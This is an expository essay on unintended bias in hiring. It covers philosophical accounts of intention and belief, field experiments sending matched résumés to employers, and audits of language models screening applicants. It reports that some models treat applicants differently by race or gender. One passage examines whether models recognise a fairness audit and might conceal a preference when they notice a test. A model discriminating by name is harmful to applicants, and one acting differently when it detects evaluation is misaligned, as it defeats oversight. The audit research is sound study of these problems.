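# Explaining systematic bias that no one intends, in people and in machine learning systems

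## Intention, intentional states and unintended bias

Employers, and the software that many of them now use to screen applications, often treat people differently by race, gender or another group marker although nobody intended them to. For example, a recruiter might get two résumés that are identical, including schooling, past jobs and age, except for the name at the top. One name is common among white Americans, the other among Black Americans. The recruiter calls the first applicant and not the second, yet sincerely believes that race should play no part in hiring. An employer might also give the same two résumés to a language model (a system trained on text to predict and produce text) and instruct it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". The model outputs "yes" for one résumé and "no" for the other, although nobody has told it to prefer either group.

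Real experiments parallel both halves of the case. *What is implicit bias?* (Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford, 2017) describes studies in which evaluators rated application materials lower when the materials indicated that the applicant was Black, and rated the same CV higher when it carried a man's name. The evaluators had professed anti-racist attitudes or a commitment to judge objectively. The effect appeared when the applicant was neither outstanding nor plainly unqualified, which left room for discretion. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the machine version on fourteen models, giving each 24,024 matched pairs and an instruction that does not mention race.

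People normally explain a person's actions by what that person believes and wants. The puzzle is whether this still works for the recruiter, whether it works at all for the model, or whether another level of explanation works better.

### What counts as a bias

A bias, in the sense that an experimenter can measure, is a systematic difference in output that depends on a given attribute of the case. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, define bias in people in nearly the same way, as the effect of cues to a social category, such as race or gender, on behaviour. They deliberately leave accuracy out of the definition, because calling a judgment about a group inaccurate requires choosing a population to check it against (the neighbourhood, the county, the whole country), and they see no principled way to choose. This does not seem to rule out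 ever speaking of accuracy, since an employer filling one post has a fairly definite pool of applicants, but it is reason enough to keep accuracy out of the definition.

Whether a bias is also unfair is a separate question. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes one case where a bias was unfair and one where it wasn't. School boards around Toronto sorted pupils into online classes by surname in 2020, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. In the other case, Stinson supervised an exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about eighty students with Z surnames were Asian. That hall had the same desks and lighting as the rest, so nobody was disadvantaged. In both cases the first letter of a surname worked as a proxy, a feature that correlates with group membership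 and can stand in for it. Sorting by surname requires no opinion of anyone, which suggests that a bias can exist without a biased attitude behind it.

The definition also has to refer only to behaviour. If "bias" names both the unequal treatment and its mental cause, one can explain the treatment by the bias, infer the bias from the treatment, and learn nothing. Gawronski and colleagues warn against this circular reasoning.

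The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) lists four uses of the word "implicit": for a psychological construct such as a hidden attitude, for a family of tests, for a set of mental processes, and for a kind of behaviour. The best-known test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that compares how fast a person pairs groups with attributes. Gawronski and colleagues call a bias implicit when the person is unaware that the category cue affects their response, and explicit when the person is aware of it. By that definition, the IAT is an odd measure of implicit bias, because most people who take it notice that they are slower and make more mistakes on the pairings that go against the stereotype.

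Holroyd and colleagues ask what a person with an implicit bias is supposed to be unaware of. People can often predict their own IAT results, which suggests that they are often aware of the bias itself. They may not know where the bias came from, but few people know where their avowed opinions came from either. Some philosophers therefore define implicit bias by a lack of direct control instead. *The “implicit bias” wording is a relic*, a commentary on Gawronski's article, proposes replacing the term with "unconscious social categorization effect".

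Awareness is a particularly poor criterion for comparing people with machines, since there is no agreed way to tell whether a language model is aware of anything. Intention is a better criterion. By that test, an implicit bias operates without the decider intending it, and often against the decider's stated views, while an explicit bias is one the decider means to act on. The two criteria can classify the same bias differently. If a recruiter notices a lean toward certain names and dislikes it, the bias is implicit by the test of intention but explicit by the test of awareness. Even if one definition covers both people and machines, the same tests may not suit both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cautions that applying tests like the IAT to algorithms uncritically can mislead, because human cognition and algorithmic systems differ.

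### Intending and believing

An intention is a plan or aim to bring something about. In philosophy, an intentional state is any mental state that is about something, such as the belief that the train is late, the desire for coffee or the fear of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern usage to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and counts intentions as one kind of intentional state. The words resemble each other through an accident of Latin, and the resemblance causes confusion in discussions of bias.

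Suppose the recruiter believes that applicants with names like the second one tend to quit within a year, and wants to fill the post only once. That belief and that desire lead the recruiter to reject the second résumé. The recruiter does not intend to discriminate against Black applicants and may never have put the belief into words, but the rejection still has an intentional explanation, one that cites what the agent believes, wants or otherwise represents. Now suppose the recruiter has no such belief and just looks a little longer at familiar names. Nobody intends the result in either case, but in the second the explanation does not involve any opinion about the applicants.

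US employment law separates intended differential treatment ("disparate treatment") from unintended "disparate impact". In disparate impact cases, plaintiffs have had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The federal government is now narrowing liability for disparate impact. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reported a Justice Department opinion against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines. The commission is close to rescinding them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

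### Three levels of explanation

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) uses a chess computer to illustrate three ways of explaining a complicated system, which he calls "stances". From the physical stance, one works out the next move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one ignores the materials, relies on what each part is for, and predicts that the machine will do what it is programmed to do unless it breaks. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as having information and goals and predicts that it will make the most rational move. Dennett considers the choice among stances practical. Someone playing against the computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance, but the same person can take the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when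 repairing the machine. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the machine "really" has beliefs, as long as ascribing them yields good predictions.

Bias is hard to explain at the intentional level because that level assumes rationality. If a creature reasons well on some subjects and badly on others, one can keep adding special beliefs to explain the lapses, but the predictions become cumbersome, and in Dennett's account one eventually moves down to the design level. One can also attribute the same behavior to either a belief or a rule. A mouse that avoids the side where the cat sits may believe "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left", or it may have a rule that takes it straight from "cat on the left" to going right. A recruiter or a model might likewise follow a rule without representing it as a belief.

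### What an explanation by belief must deliver

Citing a belief can be informative even if a rule could always replace it, provided the explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

The explanation has to specify what the person believes, and that belief has to fit the pattern. "This recruiter has something against the group" is too vague to test. If the recruiter thinks members of the group quit early, the gap should shrink when both résumés show ten years with one employer. A plain dislike of the group gives no reason to expect that.

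The state must also respond to evidence, though how strongly is disputed. Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, points out that the standard can be too loose or too strict. If a belief is any state of "taking the world to be a certain way", perceptions and daydreams qualify. If it must be readily revisable and open to reflection, infants, animals and stubborn adults have few beliefs or none. Madva proposes a standard between these, sensitivity to logical form, which requires the state to react differently to thoughts that differ in their logic, such as a claim and its negation. If the recruiter believes that people from the group quit early, and then reads a study finding that they do *not*, the recruiter may change views or attack the study's methods. Both responses take account of the "not". But if the recruiter's reluctance merely grows because "this group"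 and "quit early" have appeared together again, it comes from something other than a belief.

Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", as Stich (1978) puts it in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. Combined with suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Stich contrasts beliefs with states that influence our judgments but are cut off from the rest of our thinking. In one experiment, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph with enlarged pupils and could not say why. They had somehow registered pupil size, but could not use that information in general reasoning. A belief about quitting should be available for general reasoning and should combine with the recruiter's aims, so the gap should close for a three-month contract, where leaving within the year doesn't matter.

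The account also has to predict better than a simpler one. Suppose the simpler account is that names of this kind lower the score a little. Attributing a belief about quitting adds nothing if it predicts only the same results, but it is justified if it also correctly predicts that the gap closes for short contracts.

Attributing beliefs to a language model may require more than good prediction of its behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for examining the model's internals, because bets and rewards, the usual ways of eliciting a person's honest beliefs, do not work on a model, while all its activations and weights can be inspected. They ask that a belief-like internal representation be accurate, coherent and uniform, and that the model use it in producing output. One of their examples is hiring, where a model could rely on race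 or gender while generating a justification that cites something else.

None of this guarantees a clear yes-or-no answer. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their requirements as matters of degree. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, holds that a person who sincerely judges the races equal but is disposed to act otherwise is an in-between case. It is not quite right to say that this person believes the races are equal, or to deny it.

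### A matched-pair calculation

All these explanations depend on there being a difference to explain, and one pair of résumés can't establish that, because the recruiter may have been tired by the time they read the second. Suppose an experimenter instead sends out 1,000 matched pairs, each with one name from group A and one from group B, and randomly assigns the names to the two résumés in each pair.

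| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 500 | 40 |
| **A rejected** | 20 | 440 |

Group A gets a favourable response in 540 cases (54 percent) and group B in 520 (52 percent). The callback gap, the difference between the two rates, is 2 percentage points.

To see whether chance could produce it, look at the 60 discordant pairs, the ones in which the two applications received different decisions. The other 940 cannot tell the groups apart. If the marker made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the test for such data, McNemar's test, depends on these pairs alone. With *b* pairs favouring A and *c* favouring B, the version that Gao and colleagues use is

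$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|40-20|-1)^2}{60} = \frac{361}{60} \approx 6.0$$

The subtracted 1 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5 percent level. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 about 1.3 percent of the time.

The statistic measures how surprising the split is, and the gap measures how large the effect is. The same 40 and 20 discordant pairs among 10,000 pairs would still give a statistic of 6.0, but a gap of only 0.2 points. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, had 953 discordant pairs favouring white-sounding names and 443 favouring Black-sounding ones, a gap of 2.12 points. None of the later models they tested had this gap.

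The direction of changed decisions matters as much as their number. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing medical AI systems, notes that a count of changed decisions cannot distinguish a 40–20 split from a 30–30 one. The signed test can also miss an effect. If a recruiter favours A for sales jobs and B for care jobs, the two effects may cancel and leave the statistic near zero, although the name mattered in both. Many models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same résumé. Gao and colleagues switched that randomness off. They also drew four pairs from each job posting, and since pairs from one posting are not independent, they checked their results by resampling whole postings.

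With these precautions, 40 against 20 is good evidence that the marker made a difference. The marker is the name, which may suggest class or age as well as race. The count does not show which of the 40 B applicants were rejected because of the marker, since some pairs would have split by chance anyway. It also does not show why the marker mattered. The same result could come from a recruiter who dislikes group B, one who thinks its members quit early, one who notices familiar names more readily, or a model that has learned a regularity from its training text. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to change something else about the job or the résumé and see whether the gap changes.

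## Matched-application experiments on employers

In a correspondence study, an experimenter sends real employers applications that are alike except for a group marker, usually a name, and compares the responses. This avoids a problem with ordinary employment statistics, which leave out things that employers see. Even when an economist compares Black and white workers with the same schooling and experience, any of those missing details might explain a difference in hiring. Some researchers have sent trained actors to interviews instead, but résumés avoid the differences that remain between any two actors and the risk that actors may behave differently because they know what the experiment is about.

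### How a correspondence study is built

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) started with real résumés from two job-search websites. They removed the names and contact details, sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool, and added features such as honours or volunteer work to the stronger ones. To avoid copying a real job seeker, they used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, and replaced the schools and employers with local ones.

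Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other, using the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but they failed this check because many people did not associate them with Black people.

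The researchers found employers through Sunday job advertisements in two newspapers, covering sales, clerical, administrative and customer service work. They answered most advertisements with two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly chose which résumé of each quality got a Black-sounding name. The same résumé was therefore sometimes sent under the name Emily and sometimes under Lakisha, so the two sets of applications differed on average only in the names.

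The outcome was a phone call or email inviting the applicant to an interview. The estimate is the callback gap. With 2,435 résumés in each group, the rates were 9.65 percent for white-sounding names and 6.45 percent for Black-sounding ones, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. Treating the callbacks as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0965 \times 0.9035}{2435} + \frac{0.0645 \times 0.9355}{2435}} \approx 0.0078$$

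or 0.78 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 points. Put differently, a white-named applicant had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback and a Black-named applicant about 15. The white name was worth as much as eight more years of experience.

When the same data are counted by advertisement, about 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Of 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 produced no callbacks and 63 produced equal numbers for both groups. Employers favoured the white names in 111 cases and the Black names in 46. McNemar's test on that split gives a value of about 26, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the bias is clear in the aggregate.

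### The largest American employers

To find out which employers are biased, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied to the same companies many times, since four résumés per employer are too few to tell. They chose 108 large firms, nearly all from the Fortune 500, and aimed to sample 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county. They sent each job up to eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one white name, and usually sent the pairs a day or two apart. The experiment began in 2019 and ran in five waves, with a break early in the pandemic.

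| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Jobs | 1,323 advertisements in two cities | 11,114 jobs at 108 firms |
| Response to white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Response to Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap | 3.20 points | 2.0 points (2.1 with controls) |
| Gap relative to the Black rate | 50% | 9% |

The rounded rates in the right-hand column differ by 2.1 points, but the unrounded difference is 2.0. Kline and colleagues' headline result of 2.1 points comes from a regression that also accounts for region, wave and the other characteristics they varied. The 95 percent interval for that estimate is about 1.7 to 2.4 points.

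The gap is much smaller in relative terms than the one in Boston and Chicago, partly because these employers responded to almost a quarter of all applications, and two or three points is a small share of such a high rate. Kline and colleagues cite two other recent American experiments with gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, or 23 and 17 percent of the rate for Black applicants. Large companies may also discriminate less, as a Canadian experiment suggested, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found no relation between the gap and employer size.

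### How the gap varied between firms

Measured gaps would differ between firms even if every firm had the same underlying gap, because each estimate rests on fewer than a thousand applications. Kline and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the noise:

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{variance of measured gaps} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

After the correction, the standard deviation between firms was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The differences also lasted. Predictions from the first three waves correlated at 0.7 with the firms' underlying gaps in the last two.

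The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46 percent of the responses that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5 percent. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names and expected only about one of them to be a false alarm. Six of the 23 were car dealers or car-service companies, and the sample had only eight such firms. The team estimated that at least 61 percent of the 108 firms favoured white names to some degree (40 percent by a more cautious calculation), with a mild bias at the typical firm and a severe one at a few.

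The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation between firms was 2.7 points. Some firms favoured men and others women. Clothing shops favoured women by about 6 points.

Industry explained roughly half the variation in racial bias across firms, while location and the racial makeup of the surrounding county explained little. Racial gaps were smaller at firms with higher profits per employee, at federal contractors, and at firms that had faced more discrimination cases or citations for wage violations. The strongest predictor was how centrally a firm handled its hiring, which Kline and colleagues measured by counting the different phone numbers from which it called applicants. Firms that called from fewer numbers had smaller gaps. These correlations don't establish causes, and they have exceptions. For example, the firm with the largest estimated racial gap was a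 federal contractor.

Hiring software might also have been responsible, since 83 of the firms used an outside company's application platform. Kline and colleagues concluded that the platforms mattered little and put the platforms' share of the variation between firms at 0.1 percent. That figure seems to rest on a misplaced decimal point. Their standard deviations, 0.6 points between platforms and 1.85 between firms, imply a share of about 10 percent, which is small but not negligible.

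### Change over time and differences between countries

In *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (2017), Quillian, Pager and colleagues pooled 28 American experiments, with 55,842 applications in total, to look for trends that no single study could show. Since 1989, white applicants had received on average 36 percent more callbacks than African Americans and 24 percent more than Latinos. The gap for African Americans had not changed in 25 years, and accounting for education, gender, occupation and local labour markets made little difference. The researchers found modest evidence that the gap for Latinos had narrowed.

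Quillian and John Lee later extended the comparison to Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023) reports that their data cover 90 studies and 174,000 applications, from a British experiment in 1969 to an American one in 2019. Averaged over all six countries, discrimination had not changed. The average could hide increases in some countries and decreases in others, and the data start in 1969 for Great Britain but only in 1994 for Germany, according to *Trends in racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring in six Western countries* (2023).

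The level of discrimination differs between countries. Quillian, Heath and colleagues (2019), in *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?*, compared 97 field experiments in nine countries. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, they found discrimination against every non-white group in all nine. *We choose this CV because we choose diversity*, a study of Swedish recruiters' eye movements, cites France and Sweden as the countries with the highest levels in that comparison.

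*Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a review of experiments from around the world by researchers at Ghent University, concluded that people with disabilities, older people and less physically attractive people face more discrimination than ethnic minorities do. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, however, applicants over 40 lost only 0.6 points at the large American firms, less than a third of the racial gap. The results on age may differ because the jobs in that experiment were all entry-level, or because the oldest applicants were 58.

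### What a name signals

An employer who reads "Latoya" may picture someone from a poor family and react to that rather than to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this objection using the education of the mothers of babies who had each name. If employers were reacting to social class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race. Instead, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four combinations of race and sex. For example, 77 percent of the mothers of babies named Aisha had finished high school, compared with 31 percent for Latonya, but Aisha had a callback rate of 2.2 percent and Latonya had one of 9.1 percent.

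This is a weak test because each group had only eight or nine names, and each male name appeared on about 70 résumés. Kline and colleagues had many more applications per group and also compared names within each race and sex. They detected no effect of the particular first name, which suggests that employers responded mainly to the race and sex that a name conveyed.

Comparisons within a race can't rule out that employers attach a lower class to all distinctively Black names alike. The names in the 2004 study probably made employers more likely to do this. Among mothers who gave their daughters the study's white names, 92 percent had finished high school, compared with 61 percent for the Black names. That difference of about 31 points was larger than the 14-point difference between white and Black mothers of all baby girls in the same records. The study's names therefore differed in class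 as well as race, and the class difference was larger than the one in the population.

If employers rejected Black-sounding names because they associated them with poverty, an address in a wealthy neighbourhood should have helped those applicants more than applicants with white-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better address raised callbacks, but no more for Black names than for white ones. This is evidence against class as the whole explanation, though class may still play a part. The results apply most directly to people with distinctive names, not to Black applicants in general.

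### Unequal variance

In the early 1990s, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that even when the résumés are identical and the names signal only race, a gap can arise because employers think one group varies more in qualities the résumé does not show.

Suppose a résumé leaves the typical applicant 10 points short of what an employer wants, and the rest depends on these hidden qualities. The employer believes that they have the same average in both groups, but a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 8 in group B. If the hidden qualities follow a normal curve, the chance of reaching the standard is

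$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *x* is the quality shown on the résumé, *c* the required standard, σ the standard deviation of the hidden qualities, and Φ the share of a normal curve below a given value. This gives 16 percent for A and 11 percent for B. If callbacks follow these chances, A comes out 5 points ahead, though the employer thinks equally well of both groups on average and holds them to the same standard. Now make the résumé stronger, so that the typical applicant is 10 points *above* the standard. The chances become 84 percent for A and 89 percent for B, and the gap reverses. Depending on how good the fictitious résumés are, unequal variance can create a gap, hide one or turn it around.

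Such a gap would still be a bias, since it depends on the name, and the employer would still be treating people differently because of their group. The objection concerns what we can infer from the gap about its cause.

The economist David Neumark proposed a correction in 2012 for studies that vary the quality of the résumés. It assumes that a given credential improves an employer's opinion of applicants by the same amount in both groups. In the formula above, a rise in *x* moves the fraction by less when σ is large, so the group whose callbacks respond less to credentials should have the larger variance. A statistician who knows the ratio of the variances can remove its effect.

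In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names. Under Neumark's assumption, this suggests that employers saw more variance among Black applicants. With callback rates this low, larger variance would have helped those applicants, as it helped group A in the first example. The raw gap would therefore understate the penalty for a Black name.

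Another possible reason for the pattern, which Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest, is that busy recruiters stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name. Neumark's assumption would then fail, because credentials can't improve a recruiter's opinion if the recruiter never reads them. The pattern may also be partly luck. The improvement for white-sounding names exceeds that for Black-sounding names by 1.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published rates puts the standard error of that difference at about 1.6. Kline and colleagues' experiment doesn't resolve the question, because the associate degree given to half their applicants had no detectable effect on employers.

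### From callback to job

These experiments stop at the callback, and a gap in callbacks could shrink or grow by the time an employer makes an offer. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that they cannot translate their result into differences in hiring or pay, but they argue that fewer interviews should normally mean fewer offers. The older studies with actors offer some support, because employers tended to invite minority actors to second interviews less often and to hire a smaller share of those they did invite. Kline and colleagues also cite work in which unequal callbacks predicted later hiring decisions.

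A small callback gap may not mean fair hiring, either, because a company might invite everyone and discriminate at the interview. Kline and colleagues raise the possibility that a firm's central control of interviews only postpones discrimination to a later stage. Correspondence studies measure callbacks well, but they don't cover later stages of hiring or jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

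### Intention, belief or habit

Because names are assigned at random, these experiments can show that the name changed some employers' responses, but not whether a recruiter intended this, acted on a belief about the group, or habitually passed over unfamiliar names. *The "Big Two" in Hiring Discrimination*, a field experiment in five European countries, acknowledges that correspondence tests have been better at proving that discrimination exists than at separating employers' reasons for it, which economists usually divide into dislike of a group and assumptions about its productivity. Employers' expectations are rarely observable, as *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* points out, and asking about them could give the experiment away. *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* instead surveyed employers in four European countries about fictitious candidates.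 This yields more information about the organisations, but it records how employers intend to treat an imaginary applicant, and people with an implicit bias may not know that they would treat a real one differently.

The uneven spread across firms is indirect evidence that something about the firm seems to matter. If the gap came only from an association that nearly all Americans absorb to a similar degree, similar companies should have similar gaps, and a fifth of the firms would be unlikely to account for nearly half the lost responses. The difference could lie in the people, if managers with strong views hire others like themselves, or in how much freedom the firm gives them. Kline and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because gaps were smaller where hiring was centralised. They suspect that personnel practices determine how far individual bias affects the organisation's decisions.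 On this account, a mild bias that most recruiters share could still produce discrimination concentrated in a few companies. But central oversight would also restrain a recruiter who discriminates on purpose, so the correlation does not show that the bias is implicit.

If employers favour white names because they think customers prefer white staff, they should do so more for jobs that involve customers than for warehouse jobs. Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in industries with a lot of customer contact. Within a firm, however, a job's tasks did not reliably predict the gap. This fits a company-wide practice or culture better than a separate judgment about each job, though a real difference between jobs may have been too small to detect.

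Even inside the discriminating firms, the data fit very different kinds of recruiter. The average gap across all jobs in the experiment was 2.0 points and the standard deviation between jobs 7.3 points. From these two numbers Kline and colleagues calculated the smallest share of jobs that could be discriminating:

$$\text{share} \geq \frac{\text{mean}^2}{\text{SD}^2 + \text{mean}^2} = \frac{2.0^2}{7.3^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 0.07$$

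At that minimum, 7 percent of the jobs would have a gap of nearly 30 points and the others would have none, as one might expect if a few recruiters held firm views about Black applicants. But smaller gaps of varying size at a much larger share of the jobs could produce the same mean and standard deviation. That pattern would fit better with a slight bias that many recruiters have and few would notice.

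## Matched-application experiments on language models and hiring software

A correspondence study is easier to run on a language model than on an employer, because the experimenter can submit the same résumé to the same model as often as needed and change only the name. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models from eight developers on about 6,000 entry-level American job postings, chosen to match the mix of large firms in Kline and colleagues' experiment. They took the names from the lists in the two field studies. They gave each model one applicant at a time and required a one-word answer, without reasoning first.

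### The reversal after GPT-3.5-turbo

In the table, positive gaps favour white names or men, and "ns" marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The table gives discordant pairs as a share of all pairs in the race comparison.

| Model | Year | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs (race) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
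| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 ns | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | −0.16 ns | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 ns |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 ns | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
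| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | −0.40 | 6.9% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 ns | 7.4% | +0.11 ns |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in 2025.)

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. The results for Gemini and Grok are no longer statistically significant after correction for fourteen tests, which leaves seven models that clearly favoured Black names.

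GPT-oss-120b gave the two applications different answers in almost 12 percent of the pairs, but the differences nearly cancelled out, with 1,382 favouring the white name and 1,421 the Black one. Some of those differences may be noise, since models can give different answers to an identical question even with the randomness switched off. The same model accepted 13 percent of applicants in the race comparison and 45 percent in the gender comparison. Gao and colleagues don't explain this difference in acceptance rates, so I would not rely heavily on that row.

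Gao and colleagues give the human gap as 1.6 points, which they describe as an estimate within employers and occupations, and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger. But Kline and colleagues' own main estimate is 2.1 points, and because they assigned names at random, adjusting for employer and occupation should hardly change it. The model and the employers therefore had about the same gap in percentage points.

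However, comparing percentage points can be misleading here because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of applicants and the employers responded to about 24 percent. The model rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names (roughly 10 percent against 8), while the employers failed to respond to applicants with Black names only 3 percent more often (77 percent against 75).

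GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that clearly favoured men, and ten of the other twelve favoured women. The large American employers had an average gender gap of almost exactly zero, so the model's preference for men does not match their behaviour.

Gao and colleagues report that the two gaps are positively correlated across models. They suggest that post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers after it has learned from raw text, pushes models to favor both minority and female applicants. They give no coefficient, but the correlation calculated from their tables is 0.31 across thirteen models and −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. The positive correlation therefore depends on that one model. Among the later models, those that favored Black names more strongly did not tend to favor women more strongly.

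The evidence for a reversal across model generations has a similar weakness, because only one model represents 2023. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested several models of about that age, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that on average they were already more willing to hire women than men with the same résumé. The earlier preference for men may have been specific to GPT-3.5-turbo or to the way Gao and colleagues asked the question.

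### An audit that found no reliable difference

Results from other audits differ even on the direction of the bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists some audits that found favouritism toward women and minorities and others that found penalties against minority applicants, although both groups showed the models one application at a time. The form of the question may be one reason. In Martin Lukk's test of models allocating charitable aid, the models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals singly but penalised some minority claimants when ranking appeals side by side.

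Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took twelve profiles in each field and put forty names on each profile. Five recent models then rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. Including follow-up experiments, the study used 40,726 requests.

Some of the ranking sets contained the same profile under four names, one from each racial group, which makes the purpose fairly obvious. Others mixed four profiles of different quality to disguise this purpose. Across the disguised sets, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and list position, so better applications could not explain an advantage for one group.

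The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women against men, in three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. Black names got slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. That is about half the advantage in the charity test. Vohra and Ravikiran sensibly describe it as below their threshold rather than as zero.

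#### What the audit could have detected

A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings and tried to detect them. They estimated an added difference of 0.50 rank positions at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19, but could not distinguish differences of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

The largest ranking penalty in the charity test was 0.067 positions, which is in that undetectable range. The researchers therefore added 12,000 more ranked applications to the hiring test, which let them rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions. The smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they might have missed a penalty as large as the charity test's.

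The yes-or-no result rests on only twelve hiring profiles. With about 600 decisions per racial group, the standard error would normally be nearly 3 points, but the reported one is 0.17. That seems possible only if the models almost always gave a profile the same answer whatever the name. If most of the twelve were clear acceptances or clear rejections, the name could have made little difference, and a larger range of borderline candidates might have given a different result.

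#### List position and recognition of the test

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. This effect was about twice the largest demographic effect (0.094 against 0.049 standard deviations), but the interval for the difference between them includes zero. The evidence therefore shows that list position matters, but not that it matters more than race or gender, so the paper's title is slightly too strong.

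To test whether the models recognised the audit, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the set contained one profile under four names, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When asked to answer in their own words, they gave that kind of answer 89 percent of the time. They had also ranked all four applicants equally in every such set.

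The models also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and called those sets fairness tests just as often. Ties may therefore be their usual answer to otherwise identical applications, rather than a way to conceal a preference when they notice a test. The multiple-choice question was also unreliable, because it led the models to label 74 percent of sets with no demographic contrast as fairness tests. When they answered in their own words, they identified only 2 percent of the disguised sets as fairness tests, and none of the single applications. Recognising a test is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps that Gao and colleagues found, since their models also saw one applicant at a time. Models may still associate names like Lakisha and Jamal with the famous study that used them.

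Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a mistake in their own audit. When they reworded the instructions, ratings for Black names appeared to fall by 0.32 points, but the Black names in this part of the experiment were on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

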